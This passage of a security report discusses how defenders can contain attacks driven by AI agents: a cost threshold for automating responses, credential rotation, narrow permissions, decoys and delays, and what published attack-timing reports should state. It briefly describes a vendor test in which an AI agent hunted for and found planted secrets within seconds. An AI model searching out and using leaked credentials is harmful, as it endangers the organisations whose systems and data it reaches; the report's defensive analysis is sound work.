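In a product announcement, CrowdStrike (2026) claims that its new products will give a verdict on suspicious AI agents "in seconds" and include a switch that stops them immediately. Customers can also require a person's approval before sensitive actions. An approval that takes 15 minutes adds 15 minutes to decision time, although it also prevents some serious mistakes.

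Those mistakes set a limit on automation. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *L* the loss that immediate action would prevent, and *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting without waiting for a person pays off on average when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or:

**p > C / (C + L)**

Suppose *L* is $100,000. If logging out one employee by mistake costs $500, software should log the employee out even when only one alert in 200 is real. If shutting down a payment system by mistake costs $50,000, at least one alert in three must be real before software should act. The same company could therefore automate the first action and leave the second to a person. The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of *p*, and *p* can fall sharply when harmless AI agents start triggering the same alerts.

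Replacing a leaked password or key is a common example of a response with side effects. A Help Net Security article presenting the views of GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, recommends automating the process but warns that it may cause an outage if teams don't know which applications depend on a credential. Shared credentials make the problem worse. In a VentureBeat survey of 89 organisations that use or test AI agents, those that gave each agent its own identity were almost twice as likely to say they could withdraw its access within minutes.

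If leaked credentials are replaced before an attack, defenders don't have to respond faster than the attacker can use them. In GitGuardian's test, an agent started looking for secrets within 6 to 13 seconds and found eight of nine planted ones in every run in which it investigated. Yet more than 64% of the leaked credentials GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. Disabling a credential that has been public for four years is more useful than responding a few seconds faster to an attack that uses it.

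#### Making the attack take longer

Defenders can also win by slowing the attacker down. Eurasia Review argues that the system holding the data should refuse any request outside an account's assigned work. This refusal takes effect before anyone detects or investigates the attack. In the Azure case, locks and deletion protection stopped some of the destructive operations even though the intruder had a valid login. This approach depends on narrow permissions, so it would not have stopped the GitHub attack if the application legitimately had access to the stolen data.

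Deliberate delays by defenders lengthen the attacker's tool time. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖* reports that Microsoft recommends decoys, planted false credentials and systems that answer slowly. A two-second delay on each of 1,500 requests would add 50 minutes to an attack that sent them one at a time. By Amdahl's law, a faster model could not recover any of that time, but agents working in parallel could. Delays therefore work best on steps that the attacker has to complete in order.

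### What a timing report should state

A defender could use a published attack time more reliably if the report stated:

- **Start and stop events.** The first action the victim could have detected and the event that stopped the clock, with time stamps and the system that recorded them.
- **Starting position.** Whether the intruder began with a valid login or other access.
- **Goal and outcome.** What the attacker was trying to achieve, and how much of it succeeded.
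- **Failed attempts.** The number of targets and the time spent on failures, including those before the successful route.
- **Agents and actions.** The number of agents at work and what counts as an action.
- **Sources of delay.** Inference, tool time, overhead and waits, where the attacker's logs survive.
- **Defender's times.** Separate figures for detection, decision and containment.
- **Selection of cases.** The median as well as the record, with the number of cases and the reason for including them.
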